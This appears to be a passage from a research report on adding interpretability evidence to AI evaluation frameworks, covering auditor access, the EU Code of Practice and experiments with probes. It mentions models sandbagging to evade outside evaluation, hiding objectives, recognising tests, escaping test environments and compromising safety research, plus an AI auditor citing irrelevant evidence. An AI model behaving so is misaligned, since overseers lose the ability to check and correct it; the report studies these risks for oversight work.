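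Casper and colleagues give an example of interpretability in which an auditor is checking for sycophancy and wants to know whether a model gives different answers to users who call themselves conservative or liberal. Black-box tests can only collect examples in which it doesn't. Casper and colleagues argue that if a classifier could not use the model's activations to tell the two groups apart, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the model will not flatter them differently.

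That reassuring result is unlikely, however, because a model that can discuss a user's political statement has to represent it somehow. A classifier will probably find the difference even if the model treats both groups alike. The auditor would then need to test whether the model uses this information when it answers. If the classifier found no difference, the information might still be present in a form it could not detect.

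The hidden-objective experiment described earlier provides some support for deeper access, but it could not separate the contribution of the weights from that of the training data.

### Security and trade secrets

Developers may fear that an auditor will leak a model. Others could misuse the leaked weights, and competitors could benefit from knowing the model's design. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards against this risk.

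A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors run analyses through an API. In one proposal, auditors write their tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. But with enough results, an auditor might still reconstruct parts of the model. For example, if an API reveals that a weight multiplied by an activation equals 6, and that the activation is 2, the weight must be 3. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests. They acknowledge that no one has yet worked out how to make such an API comprehensive, flexible and secure at once.

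Auditors who need full access could work at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Financial auditors already work under confidentiality agreements, fixed terms of engagement and rules against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's employees may be a greater threat to its trade secrets than auditors are, because AI companies recruit from one another.

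Charnock and colleagues describe further risks. Even output probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge between them, and a malicious evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards for a cyberattack. Staff also have to set up and supervise the access. The proposed remedies include accounts that expire automatically, access to only what each evaluator needs, and one employee to coordinate the work.

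Charnock and colleagues think these measures can probably control the risks. They also note that companies often volunteer for outside assessments, which suggests that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks. But companies that volunteer for a black-box test may judge a white-box test differently. Casper and colleagues rely mainly on precedents from other industries, which have not shown that the safeguards would protect a leading AI model. Caution is reasonable because a developer can't recall weights once someone has stolen and copied them.

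Developers may also have motives besides security for refusing access. A thorough audit may expose poor performance or careless risk management, which could damage a developer's reputation or make it legally liable. Casper and colleagues also cite Google's lobbying over a draft of the AI Act in 2021, in which Google claimed that there would "always be better methods" of verifying a system's performance, such as auditing inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It concerned source code, not weights, and there is no evidence that it influenced the framework Google DeepMind's researchers published two years later.

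Lack of access is a good explanation for why the ARIA pilot did not ask for internal evidence, since NIST could reach the applications only through an API. It is a poor explanation for the DeepMind framework, which gives developers the main responsibility for capability evaluation. Developers already have the weights, so the framework could have recommended internal evidence to them without asking anyone to share a model.

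### The methods are unsettled

A framework meant for many developers works best with tests that different people can repeat and compare. Weidinger and colleagues complain that existing evaluations vary so much between organisations that they are hard to compare or reproduce, and call for standard ones. Benchmarks are easy to standardise because every model can receive the same questions.

A probe is harder to transfer between models. Models differ in the number and arrangement of their activations, so the evaluator has to train a new probe for each one and choose which stage to read. Suppose probes for deception score 0.95 on one model and 0.85 on another. The second model may represent deception less clearly, or the evaluator may have chosen a worse stage or used examples that suited the first model better. Several of the tools also have known reliability problems, and Anthropic's three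 measures of test recognition disagreed even on a single model.

Another reason is timing. NIST's main framework and the DeepMind one both appeared in 2023, when researchers had only just begun to apply sparse autoencoders to large language models. Casper and colleagues, writing in 2024, could cite only a few such attempts, two of them from 2023. The frameworks could hardly have included a standard test based on such a new technique.

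However, behavioural tests also lacked settled standards. Casper and colleagues found no widely adopted norms for any kind of AI audit in January 2024. Weidinger and colleagues recommend both benchmarks and forecasts, even though they warn that benchmarks are narrow and that forecasts depend on their assumptions. They also define evaluation to include open-ended exploration, which doesn't require a standard score. For example, an evaluator could examine activations to find out what to test next.

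Some evaluations compare versions of the same model. A developer might, for example, want to know whether a week of training has made a model more deceptive. The lack of a common scale is a good reason not to rank companies by their probe scores, but it doesn't justify leaving probes off a list of methods.

### Standards leave the method open

NIST wrote its main framework for organisations of every kind, from software developers to banks that buy a model through an API and so can't probe its internals. MEASURE 2.9, the outcome on explaining a model, therefore leaves the method to the organisation. This also keeps the framework from going out of date when methods improve.

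But NIST's Generative AI Profile does name methods, including gradient-based attribution. The DeepMind framework isn't a general standard, and it names nine groups of methods. A preference for standards that leave the choice of method open can explain why a document doesn't require internal evidence, but not why it names other methods and omits internal ones.

### Separate fields and separate teams

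The DeepMind framework's citations are some evidence of its origins. When Weidinger and colleagues introduce their sociotechnical approach, they cite Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 work on bias in computer systems, later work on fairness by Dwork and colleagues and by Barocas and Selbst, and research on auditing by Raji and colleagues. The framework's system safety argument comes from engineering. Much of this research is about whether a system treats groups of people differently or how an institution uses it, and an evaluator can often answer such questions from decisions and records.

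The two studies they cite for examining a model's "learned associations" fit this pattern, since both measure social bias. Internal evidence entered the framework through fairness research, whereas Casper and colleagues often link the study of internals to backdoors, jailbreaks, deception and hidden abilities.

The two fields overlap, however. Casper and colleagues cite well-known research on discrimination alongside work on sparse autoencoders, and they mention the use of internal methods to study fairness in image classifiers. Weidinger and colleagues cite work on extreme risks and describe advanced capabilities as possible safety hazards. Both groups may also have known or considered research that they did not cite.

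A division of work within Google DeepMind could have had a similar effect. The framework's 13 authors all list Google DeepMind as their affiliation. Elsewhere at Google, Kramár and colleagues later built probes for Gemini, and neither of their paper's first two authors is among the 13. They built the probes to catch harmful requests, not to judge the model before release. When Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro for situational awareness and stealth, it relied on the model's outputs.

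Weidinger and colleagues refer to "currently disparate communities" with an interest in AI safety and discuss how these could work together, so they recognised a separation, though they don't attribute it to their own company. The rest of the evidence is weak because two papers from a large company would often have different authors, and the work on probes appeared more than two years after the framework. This evidence is consistent with a division of labour but does not show that one existed in 2023 or that it caused the omission.

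### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, and companies that follow the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. The signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter applies to the most advanced models, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test them.

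The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, in a chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), requires signatories to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Measure 3.2 calls for "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" of a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances (including the tools and computing power available to it) or effects.

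The measure lists eight example methods: question-and-answer sets, task-based evaluations, benchmarks, red teaming, human uplift studies, model organisms, simulations and proxy evaluations for classified material. A human uplift study tests whether people can do more with a model than without it. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a fault to study it. None of the eight is a method for examining internals, although researchers could apply such a method to a model organism.

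Appendix 3.4 states more explicitly that evaluation teams need adequate access, including, "as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits", written reasoning and the model version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must consider the security risks of such access and take suitable precautions. Appendix 3.5 extends the provisions on access, information and time to independent outside evaluators. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations, far longer than the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had.

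Samwald and colleagues also recognise problems that internal evidence might help to solve. They list a lack of explainability and a model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated as possible sources of risk. Appendix 3.2 requires evaluators to minimise the risk of deception during tests, including sandbagging. But the techniques it suggests, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and more computing power, all aim to draw out better performance, and none involves checking the activations for knowledge that the model withholds.

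Other provisions also rely on outputs. Measure 7.3 requires a signatory's report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It does not require samples of activations. The report must also describe the access that internal and external evaluators received, so the AI Office should be able to learn whether anyone could examine the model's internals.

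A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the existing one on relevant benchmarks. A model that underperformed on purpose could meet that condition, and outside evaluators might then never examine it. The developer must also have no reasonable grounds to believe the new model is materially riskier, but the developer may not have looked inside the model for such grounds.

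The main uncertainty is the meaning of "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code allows an appropriate measure to be best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They propose a level of access for each:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the Code | When it may be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | Minor updates or models with low systemic risk |
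| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | State of the art | Significant increases in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

This is the researchers' interpretation, not the Commission's. If they are right, the Code's opening statements favour more than black-box access, because they say that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art. Grey-box access can include some activations. A developer could still argue that black-box access is enough for a particular model, and the Code doesn't specify what evidence would refute that argument.

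### How the AI Office has applied it

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now request documents, evaluate models itself, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* connects their timing with a series of cybersecurity incidents at major AI companies. One set of requests covered safety, security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate,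 the AI Office can then evaluate a model itself.

In November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which had taken place in Europe and which models were involved. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Press accounts mention no question about activations, but they describe the requests only in outline.

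The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing models and is discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* explains that the AI Office has also proposed scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. These plans could improve access and expertise, but neither announcement specifies access to model internals.

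The most relevant plan is for embedded evaluations, in which outside experts work within a company for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites proposals for a January 2027 workshop and describes "employee-like access" to internal models, systems, staff and documents. Its examples include training data, deployment logs, monitoring systems and incident records. It doesn't mention activations, but the list is only illustrative, and an employee studying a model's internals would need them.

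Access alone may not be enough. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that developers also choose what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and wants a public taxonomy to make these choices visible. The concern applies to internal evidence as much as to benchmarks, since a developer could train several probes and report only the one that detected no problem.

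### Which explanations survive the comparison

The frameworks' attention to context is a poor explanation for why they seldom ask for internal evidence. Samwald and colleagues ask developers to consider the software around a model, the number of its users and the vulnerability of the setting in which people use it. They also name activations and gradients, which are internal evidence. Attention to context is therefore compatible with collecting internal evidence, though internal evidence can't replace studies of users and society.

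The preference for open standards also explains little. The Code leaves the choice of methods to developers, but it still lists eight examples. It could have included a ninth that examines model internals without requiring anyone to use it.

Lack of access is still a good explanation for why outside evaluators seldom use internal evidence. The Code formally reduces this obstacle, but the phrase "as appropriate" leaves much to negotiation, and security is a real concern. Lack of access can't explain why Measure 3.2 lists no internal method, because the measure also covers developers' own teams.

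A lack of settled methods explains that gap better. The Code requires reproducible evaluations and, for the four specified risks, measurable thresholds based mainly on capabilities. A benchmark can easily produce a number for such a threshold, but there is no agreed way yet to get one from activations. That would explain why the Code allows access to internals without specifying what evaluators should do with it. The explanation is incomplete, though, because the Code lists model organisms, which are also a new and unstandardised method.

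The separation between fields is unlikely to be the whole reason the frameworks seldom ask for internal evidence. The chapter's named contributors include Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Anka Reuel, who led the survey of social impact evaluations described earlier. Even with such varied experience, the group produced a list without internal methods. The risks each framework has to cover may matter more. The Code deals with loss of control and deception during tests, where outputs may be misleading, and it names activations. The DeepMind framework covers a much wider range of harms, many of which an evaluator can observe in outputs or in people, while NIST's profile sets aside speculative risks from future systems.

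The comparison can't prove this, because the Code and the DeepMind framework differ in authors and date as well as in the risks they cover. By July 2025, researchers also had better tools and more evidence that models could recognise tests. Most likely, the choice of risks and the state of the evidence determined whether authors thought of internals, and the lack of an agreed test then kept internal methods off the list. Even if they had been listed, outside evaluators would have struggled to use them because their access was limited.

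## How internal evidence could enter a layered evaluation

The EU Code of Practice provides a way to access a model's activations but lists no method for using them. Anyone who wanted to add internal evidence to a layered framework would first have to decide where it belongs. It could be another method in the capability layer, a separate layer beneath it, or a way to check whether the tests in any layer measure what evaluators think they measure.

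### One more method in the capability layer

Adding a method would change the DeepMind framework least, because its definition of the capability layer already covers a system's technical components. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue for treating interpretability as a form of evaluation, though they don't assign it to a layer. They write that a developer could use it to find the cause of a known fault and repair it, detect a faulty method behind an answer that looks right, or predict failures on untested inputs.

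Lee and colleagues set three conditions for this. A claim about a model's internals must be falsifiable, so that some test could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, so that the same mechanism turns up when someone repeats the analysis or changes an irrelevant detail. It must also be predictive, which means stating in advance how the model will behave under new conditions. They rate four families of methods:

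| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that experts have named, then computes its answer from them. In one study of knee X-rays, the model became more accurate when specialists corrected the concepts it had predicted. An attention map shows which parts of the input a model's attention components drew on. Sparse autoencoders score badly on reproducibility because their features depend on the text that researchers used to build them. In one experiment, a refusal feature that researchers found in chat conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text.

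None of the four families meets all three conditions, but many behavioural tests would fail them too. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on language models, cites studies in which trivial changes to a prompt, such as extra spaces, shifted a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A framework that accepted only methods meeting every condition would have to drop some of its benchmarks. It makes more sense to match the method to the claim. For example, a probe can be used to flag transcripts for review even if it doesn't explain them.

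### A separate layer beneath it

A separate layer for model internals is an option constructed for this report; the nearest published proposal stops short of it. The layer would fit awkwardly into DeepMind's scheme, which divides evaluations by target, because a probe and a benchmark both target the model. Separating them would mean also dividing evaluations by type of evidence. Putting the new layer at the bottom would also wrongly imply that the other layers depend on it, since a study of job losses doesn't require data on activations.

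The main advantage of giving evidence from model internals its own heading is that its absence would be visible. A developer can fill the capability layer with benchmarks and never mention internals, but would have to leave a separate heading blank or explain the omission.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) come closest to this option in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They propose adding "mechanistic-evidence classes" to the voluntary access that developers already give outside evaluators. They don't call these classes a layer, and they want them only for certain claims.

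| Claim | Behavioural evidence | Internal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model's bias or fragility stays within a limit | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has a capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| The model does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

They include the last two rows because a model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model without one. They accept that interpretability can't yet distinguish the two, so they propose a voluntary pilot instead of a legal requirement.

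In the pilot, a developer makes a specific claim, for example that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. It supports the claim with refusal rates and three findings from inside the model:

- a probe that predicts from the activations whether a prompt is one the model should refuse
- a patching experiment that identifies components without which refusals fall sharply
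- a comparison showing that the probe's direction or the mechanism appeared during safety training.

An outside verifier repeats the analyses on sealed hardware that keeps the weights secret. An independent body sets minimum results beforehand, including an AUROC of 0.95 for the probe, and the verifier publishes the outcome even if the findings don't replicate. Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and smaller patching experiments feasible now for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They call full patching in such an environment aspirational for models above 405 billion parameters.

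Agreement between three methods would be more convincing than a good result from one. But the minimum for the probe is weaker than it looks, since the falsification probe described earlier exceeded it and still missed most cases at a low false-alarm rate. The pilot also tests a different kind of claim from the ones that motivate it. All three findings could confirm that a model has a working refusal mechanism even if the model also had a hidden objective that none of them addressed.

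Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their proposal is a related one, that standardised internal evidence might make weak assurance look more scientific. If the pilot fails, they would rather governments asked developers to make more modest claims than accepted poor evidence for ambitious ones.

### A check on what a test measures

Psychologists have long had to justify tests of things they cannot observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces formal assessments of construct validity to this work. Lin describes five sources of evidence for construct validity: the content of the test, the response processes, the internal structure of the scores, their relation to other measures, and the consequences of using them. The main American standards for educational and psychological testing also recognise these five sources.

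Response-process evidence concerns how a test-taker reached an answer. A pupil can get a sum right by working it out, remembering it or copying it, and only the first shows skill at arithmetic. To distinguish these cases, an examiner can ask the pupil to think aloud. *When the Target Domain Changes* (2026) also lists records of keystrokes, revisions and interactions with the software as evidence for English tests taken with AI tools. Lin's example of a misleading response process is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its handler's involuntary movements.

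Lin applies the idea to language models. In one study, Llama 2 70B scored higher than humans and GPT-4 on a difficult test of recognising social blunders. The test rewarded answers that assumed a character didn't know some fact, and the model tended to give such answers regardless of the story. When the researchers added stories implying that the character did know, the model's answers didn't adjust, which showed that its high score had come from this tendency rather than from understanding the scene.

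The researchers found this by changing the stories, without examining any activations. Response-process evidence can therefore be behavioural, and Lin says little about interpretability tools. A model's written reasoning is the closest equivalent to thinking aloud, but it may not match how the model reached its answer. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) likewise recommends examining the reasoning as well as whether the answers are correct. It uses the term "procedural validity" for the match between internal processes and the quality being tested.

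*Benchmark Profiling* (2025) takes the further step of using model internals. It disables parameters linked to a particular ability and runs the benchmark again:

reliance on an ability = normal score − score with that ability's parameters disabled

Suppose a model scores 70 on a benchmark for reasoning. Disabling the parameters linked to reasoning lowers the score to 66, and disabling those linked to factual recall lowers it to 45. The benchmark then depends much more on recall than its name suggests, at least for this model. The evaluator would also have to disable an equal number of random parameters for comparison, and check that the parameters linked to each ability do correspond to it.

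A flaw in a test doesn't prove that a model exploited it. Lee and colleagues discuss tests in which a model must decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. In several popular datasets, a model could often answer correctly from only one of the sentences. Later research found that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily use this shortcut. An evaluator who knew only about the flaw might have dismissed a valid score. Evidence about how the model processed the sentences could have prevented that.

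Safety benchmarks also need such checks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often ranked models quite differently. When two benchmarks disagree in this way, one may be invalid, or they may define the concept in different but reasonable ways. Disabling the same parameters in a model and comparing how the two scores change could help distinguish these explanations.

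Questions of validity arise in every layer. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) apply one measurement framework to capabilities, risks and impacts. The framework separates the broad concept, a precise definition of it, the instrument and the resulting measurements. They criticise AI researchers for often going straight from the concept to the instrument. Using model internals to check validity at all three layers is this report's extension of their work, and it becomes less useful the further a layer is from the model.

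In a user study, people are the test-takers, so the relevant response process is theirs. The model's activations could still reveal whether it behaved in the study as it does in ordinary use, for example by showing that it classified the participants as testers. At the systemic layer, a survey of trust in the news can be invalid because its questions are ambiguous, and examining a model's internals would not reveal that.

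The same probe could serve as both the validity check and the extra method. The validity check is easier with current tools, however, because it needs only enough evidence to show that a particular score has another explanation, not a finding that holds for the whole model.

### A constructed case: medical advice and education

Suppose a health chatbot gives poorer advice to users it infers to be less educated. The case and its numbers are invented, but the concern is realistic because models can pick up clues about education from a user's words. The broad concept is fair medical advice, which might be defined precisely as giving people with the same urgent symptoms the same warning to seek care, whatever their education. A missing warning would count as poorer advice, but simpler wording would not, because it may help the reader.

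The evaluator trains a probe to distinguish users who left school at 16 from graduates, and it classifies 90 per cent of new conversations correctly. This shows that the activations contain information about education, but not that the advice depends on it.

For the behavioural test, the evaluator writes 500 questions about urgent symptoms, each in two versions that differ only in a remark about the user's schooling. Doctors who can't see the remark check the answers. They find the necessary warning in 90 per cent of answers to graduates (450) and 78 per cent of answers to early school-leavers (390). This difference of 12 percentage points establishes that the remark changes the quality of the advice. The test needs no access to the model's internals, which supports Seth and Sankarapu's view that behavioural evidence is sufficient for claims about bias.

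The evaluator can then return to the activations to look for the cause, using a form of activation patching that Barez and colleagues call an interchange test. The evaluator replaces the probe's reading for an early school-leaver with the one for a graduate. Suppose the share of answers with a warning rises from 78 to 87 per cent, while swapping an unrelated direction raises it to 79:

share of the gap explained = (87 − 79) ÷ (90 − 78) = 8 ÷ 12 = 67 per cent

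The model therefore appears to use this information, and it accounts for about two-thirds of the gap. But the direction may not represent education. Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with a translation model that makes "the doctor" masculine in Spanish. If every doctor in the data is a man, a unit that responds to doctors looks the same as one that responds to men. In the medical case, early school-leavers might make more spelling mistakes, so the direction could represent spelling. To tell which it represents, the evaluator would need conversations in which more education doesn't go with better spelling, such as those with graduates who spell badly.

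The distinction affects how a developer would fix the model. A developer who knew only the behavioural result might train the model to ignore remarks about schooling. The model would then pass the same test but could still give worse advice to people who misspell their symptoms. More varied prompts might reveal this problem too, if the evaluator thought to try them.

Internal evidence could also improve a test that missed the problem. Medical benchmarks often use exam questions in clinical language. If the probe showed that the model represents the writer of such questions as highly educated, a high score would be evidence about the advice educated users get. The evaluator would have reason to rewrite the questions in everyday language and run the benchmark again.

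In the user study, the evaluator recruits people with and without degrees, gives them descriptions of symptoms and lets them question the chatbot in their own words. Half of each group, chosen at random, use the ordinary chatbot. The others use a version in which the evaluator has suppressed the education signal.

| Participants | Correct decision with the ordinary chatbot | Correct decision with the signal suppressed |
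|---|---|---|
| Without a degree | 50% | 56% |
| With a degree | 64% | 64% |

This shows that the signal changes what people decide to do. The effect is 6 percentage points, half the size of the gap in the answers, perhaps because some people would have sought care without a warning. Suppressing the signal leaves 8 points of the original 14-point difference between the groups. These must have other causes, such as which symptoms people mention, so fixing the model's use of the signal would not remove them.

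**The population study.** A simple calculation gives a first idea of the scale. If a million people without degrees use the chatbot, and each asks about urgent symptoms once in ten years on average, then:

extra wrong decisions per year = 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.06 = 6,000

Real behaviour could make this figure too high or too low. Relatives may persuade some people to see a doctor, while others may stop calling an advice line because the chatbot is easier. Researchers could compare medical records from regions where the chatbot became available at different times. Suppose late treatment falls from 20 to 18 per cent among people without degrees and from 15 to 10 per cent among graduates. Both groups are better off, but the gap has grown from 5 to 8 percentage points. None of the other studies could show this, because they don't compare outcomes with and without the chatbot.

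| Evidence | What it would establish | What evaluators lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe and interchange test | The model represents something linked to education, and its advice depends on it | A likely cause, and a warning that a repair may be too narrow |
| Behavioural test | The advice is worse when a user mentions little schooling | Proof that the information in the activations affects the advice |
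| User study | Worse advice leads people to worse decisions | The size of the effect on real people, and the share that comes from the model |
| Population study | Health outcomes and the gap between groups change | The scale of the harm, and any benefit to weigh against it |

The behavioural test is a better starting point than the probe because it needs few resources and directly examines the suspected fault. The probe becomes worth running once there is a gap to explain or a repair to check.

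Work on algorithms in public services supports including the outer layers. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) uses operational data from a public employment agency to measure how much an audit of the model alone misses. It also cites audits of police facial recognition in which systems could meet technical criteria and still fail wider social requirements.

### What an AI auditor did with internal evidence

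Good evidence helps only if evaluators interpret it correctly. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested this with an AI auditor, Qwen 2.5 7B. For each passage from a law or policy on AI, the auditor had to identify the duties and risks and cite evidence for each finding. The 60 passages came from 11 documents, including the EU's AI Act and Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms.

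The passage, the instructions and the auditor stayed the same while Yoo varied the evidence. With ten versions of the evidence for each passage, the auditor wrote 600 reports. Four versions matter most:

- Surface evidence consisted of important sentences from the passage, with notes.
- Internal evidence came from another model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage. It included sparse-autoencoder features, the words the model leaned towards at intermediate stages, the effects of steering, and short descriptions of activations.
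- The hybrid version combined the surface and internal evidence.
- The control contained internal evidence from a different passage, and the auditor did not know this.

Human reviewers wrote a reference answer for each passage before seeing any reports. They then scored the 240 reports from these four versions on a scale from 1 to 5. "Grounding" is how well a report tied its claims to the passage. "Misuse" is how far it overread, overcited or relied on irrelevant internal evidence, so lower misuse scores are better.

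| Evidence | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Hybrid | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Control (wrong passage) | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Adding internal evidence to surface evidence raised usefulness from 4.68 to 4.92. Of the 60 passages, the hybrid report was more useful for 17, less useful for 3 and equally useful for 40. Misuse rose for every passage, from 1.00 to 2.13 overall. Part of that increase was unavoidable because the surface version contained no internal evidence to misuse.

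The most worrying result came from the control, where 39 of the auditor's 60 reports were largely correct about the passage but relied heavily on irrelevant evidence, scoring at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. Only 3 of those 39 reports included a warning that the evidence was weak. For example, one passage required officials to keep information confidential and gave the public a way to complain. The auditor correctly described the confidentiality duty but supported its report with evidence about transparency from another case, which a reader who checked only the conclusion would have missed.

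The number of citations also didn't help identify wrong evidence. The auditor cited about 10 pieces of evidence per report when it had the right internal evidence, nearly as many when it had the wrong evidence, and about 4 when it had only surface evidence. It cited sparse-autoencoder features especially often, and their readable labels sound relevant to many policies. It cited 93 per cent of the available features in the internal version and 96 per cent in the control.

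Yoo also used activation patching to test whether Gemma's internals affected its answers to small questions about the policies. For questions about whether something was obligatory, two stages near the start of the network had a clear effect, but the effect disappeared when Yoo reframed the prompt. For questions about who had authority, no stage passed the test. The labels in the auditor's reports therefore suggested a much broader understanding of the model than the patching supported.

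The experiment has important limits. Both models were small, and Yoo tested only one auditor. A stronger model or a trained person might have noticed the mismatched evidence. The hybrid version contained about 23 pieces of evidence and the surface version about 3, so the gain in usefulness may have come from the amount or variety of the evidence. In a check on 20 of the passages, two reviewers gave the same usefulness score to only 53 per cent of reports, so the gain of 0.24 points looks modest.

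The task also put internal evidence at a disadvantage. The correct answer was always in the passage, so the auditor never needed to know what was happening inside Gemma. Internal evidence is more useful when a model may be withholding knowledge. Yoo's results are therefore a poor guide to how useful such evidence is in a safety evaluation, but they show how easily an auditor can cite it without checking its relevance.

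Evaluators could adapt the control to their own work by occasionally giving a team activation descriptions from the wrong conversation. If the team reached the same conclusions with the same confidence, the descriptions would not have been informing its judgement.

Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake of leaving useful evidence unused. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) studied an audit to decide whether a model's training data had included toxic comments. Showing the most important sparse-autoencoder features made better decisions possible, but the benefit levelled off after three features. The remaining shortfall suggested that some available information was going unused, and the study recommends addressing this with measures such as training. The AI investigator in the audit benchmark described earlier had a similar problem.

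### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders usually learn about a leading model's internals from its developer's system card, and they have trouble checking even the card's simpler results. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and others from OpenAI and Google. Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's own testing software or methods, others on very large computing budgets or on settings unavailable through the public API.

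Simula found similar practices at the other companies and credits Anthropic with disclosing more than they do about comparisons with other models and about test questions in the training data. It also criticises how the card presents bad news. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The card includes this result, but Simula says it appears beneath a reassuring headline.

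Simula's findings concern benchmarks and presentation, but internal evidence would be even harder to reproduce. Someone with API access can put similar questions to a model, but to repeat a probe's result they would need the activations, the probe's training examples, the stage it read and the threshold for an alarm. They would also need agreed standards for judging the result. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes developing such standards through continuous public review of published findings, and acknowledges that exhaustive checks on the largest models may require too much computing power.

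The idea of using interpretability in audits predates both layered frameworks. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) looked for ways to make developers' claims verifiable. They expected interpretability to become "a key component of AI system audits" in areas where mistakes can harm people's rights or welfare, and urged developers and funders to support research for that purpose. They wanted explanations that gave users enough insight and accurately reflected the model, and warned that misleading ones could create "unjustified trust". Six years later, the auditor in Yoo's experiment created much the same danger, because its correct conclusions made irrelevant evidence look sound.

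Brundage and colleagues also treated AI development as a sociotechnical system and listed interpretability alongside measures such as outside audits, incident reports and secure hardware. They treated studying a model's internals as compatible with studying the institutions around it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a later proposal with the same lead author, is more specific about when auditors should examine model internals. It defines four levels of assurance, which differ in how much auditors can verify for themselves.

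| Level | Access to the model | Use of internal evidence | Expected readiness, as of January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Black-box, plus output probabilities and written reasoning | None specified | Already possible | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Grey-box | Helps to investigate sandbagging and other behaviour that is hard to detect | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
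| 3: high | White-box | Comprehensive interpretability research | Possibly early 2027, with investment | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | White-box, with inspection of weights and hardware | No further methods specified | Possibly late 2027, with investment | Several million dollars a year |

This scheme ties internal evidence to the confidence an audit must provide rather than to a layer, so an auditor would look inside a model when the stakes justify it. The proposal recommends level 1 as a minimum for leading developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. At level 1, auditors take most of a company's statements on trust. An auditor of the invented health chatbot could run the paired questions at that level and find the missing warnings, but would have to accept the developer's word about why they were missing.
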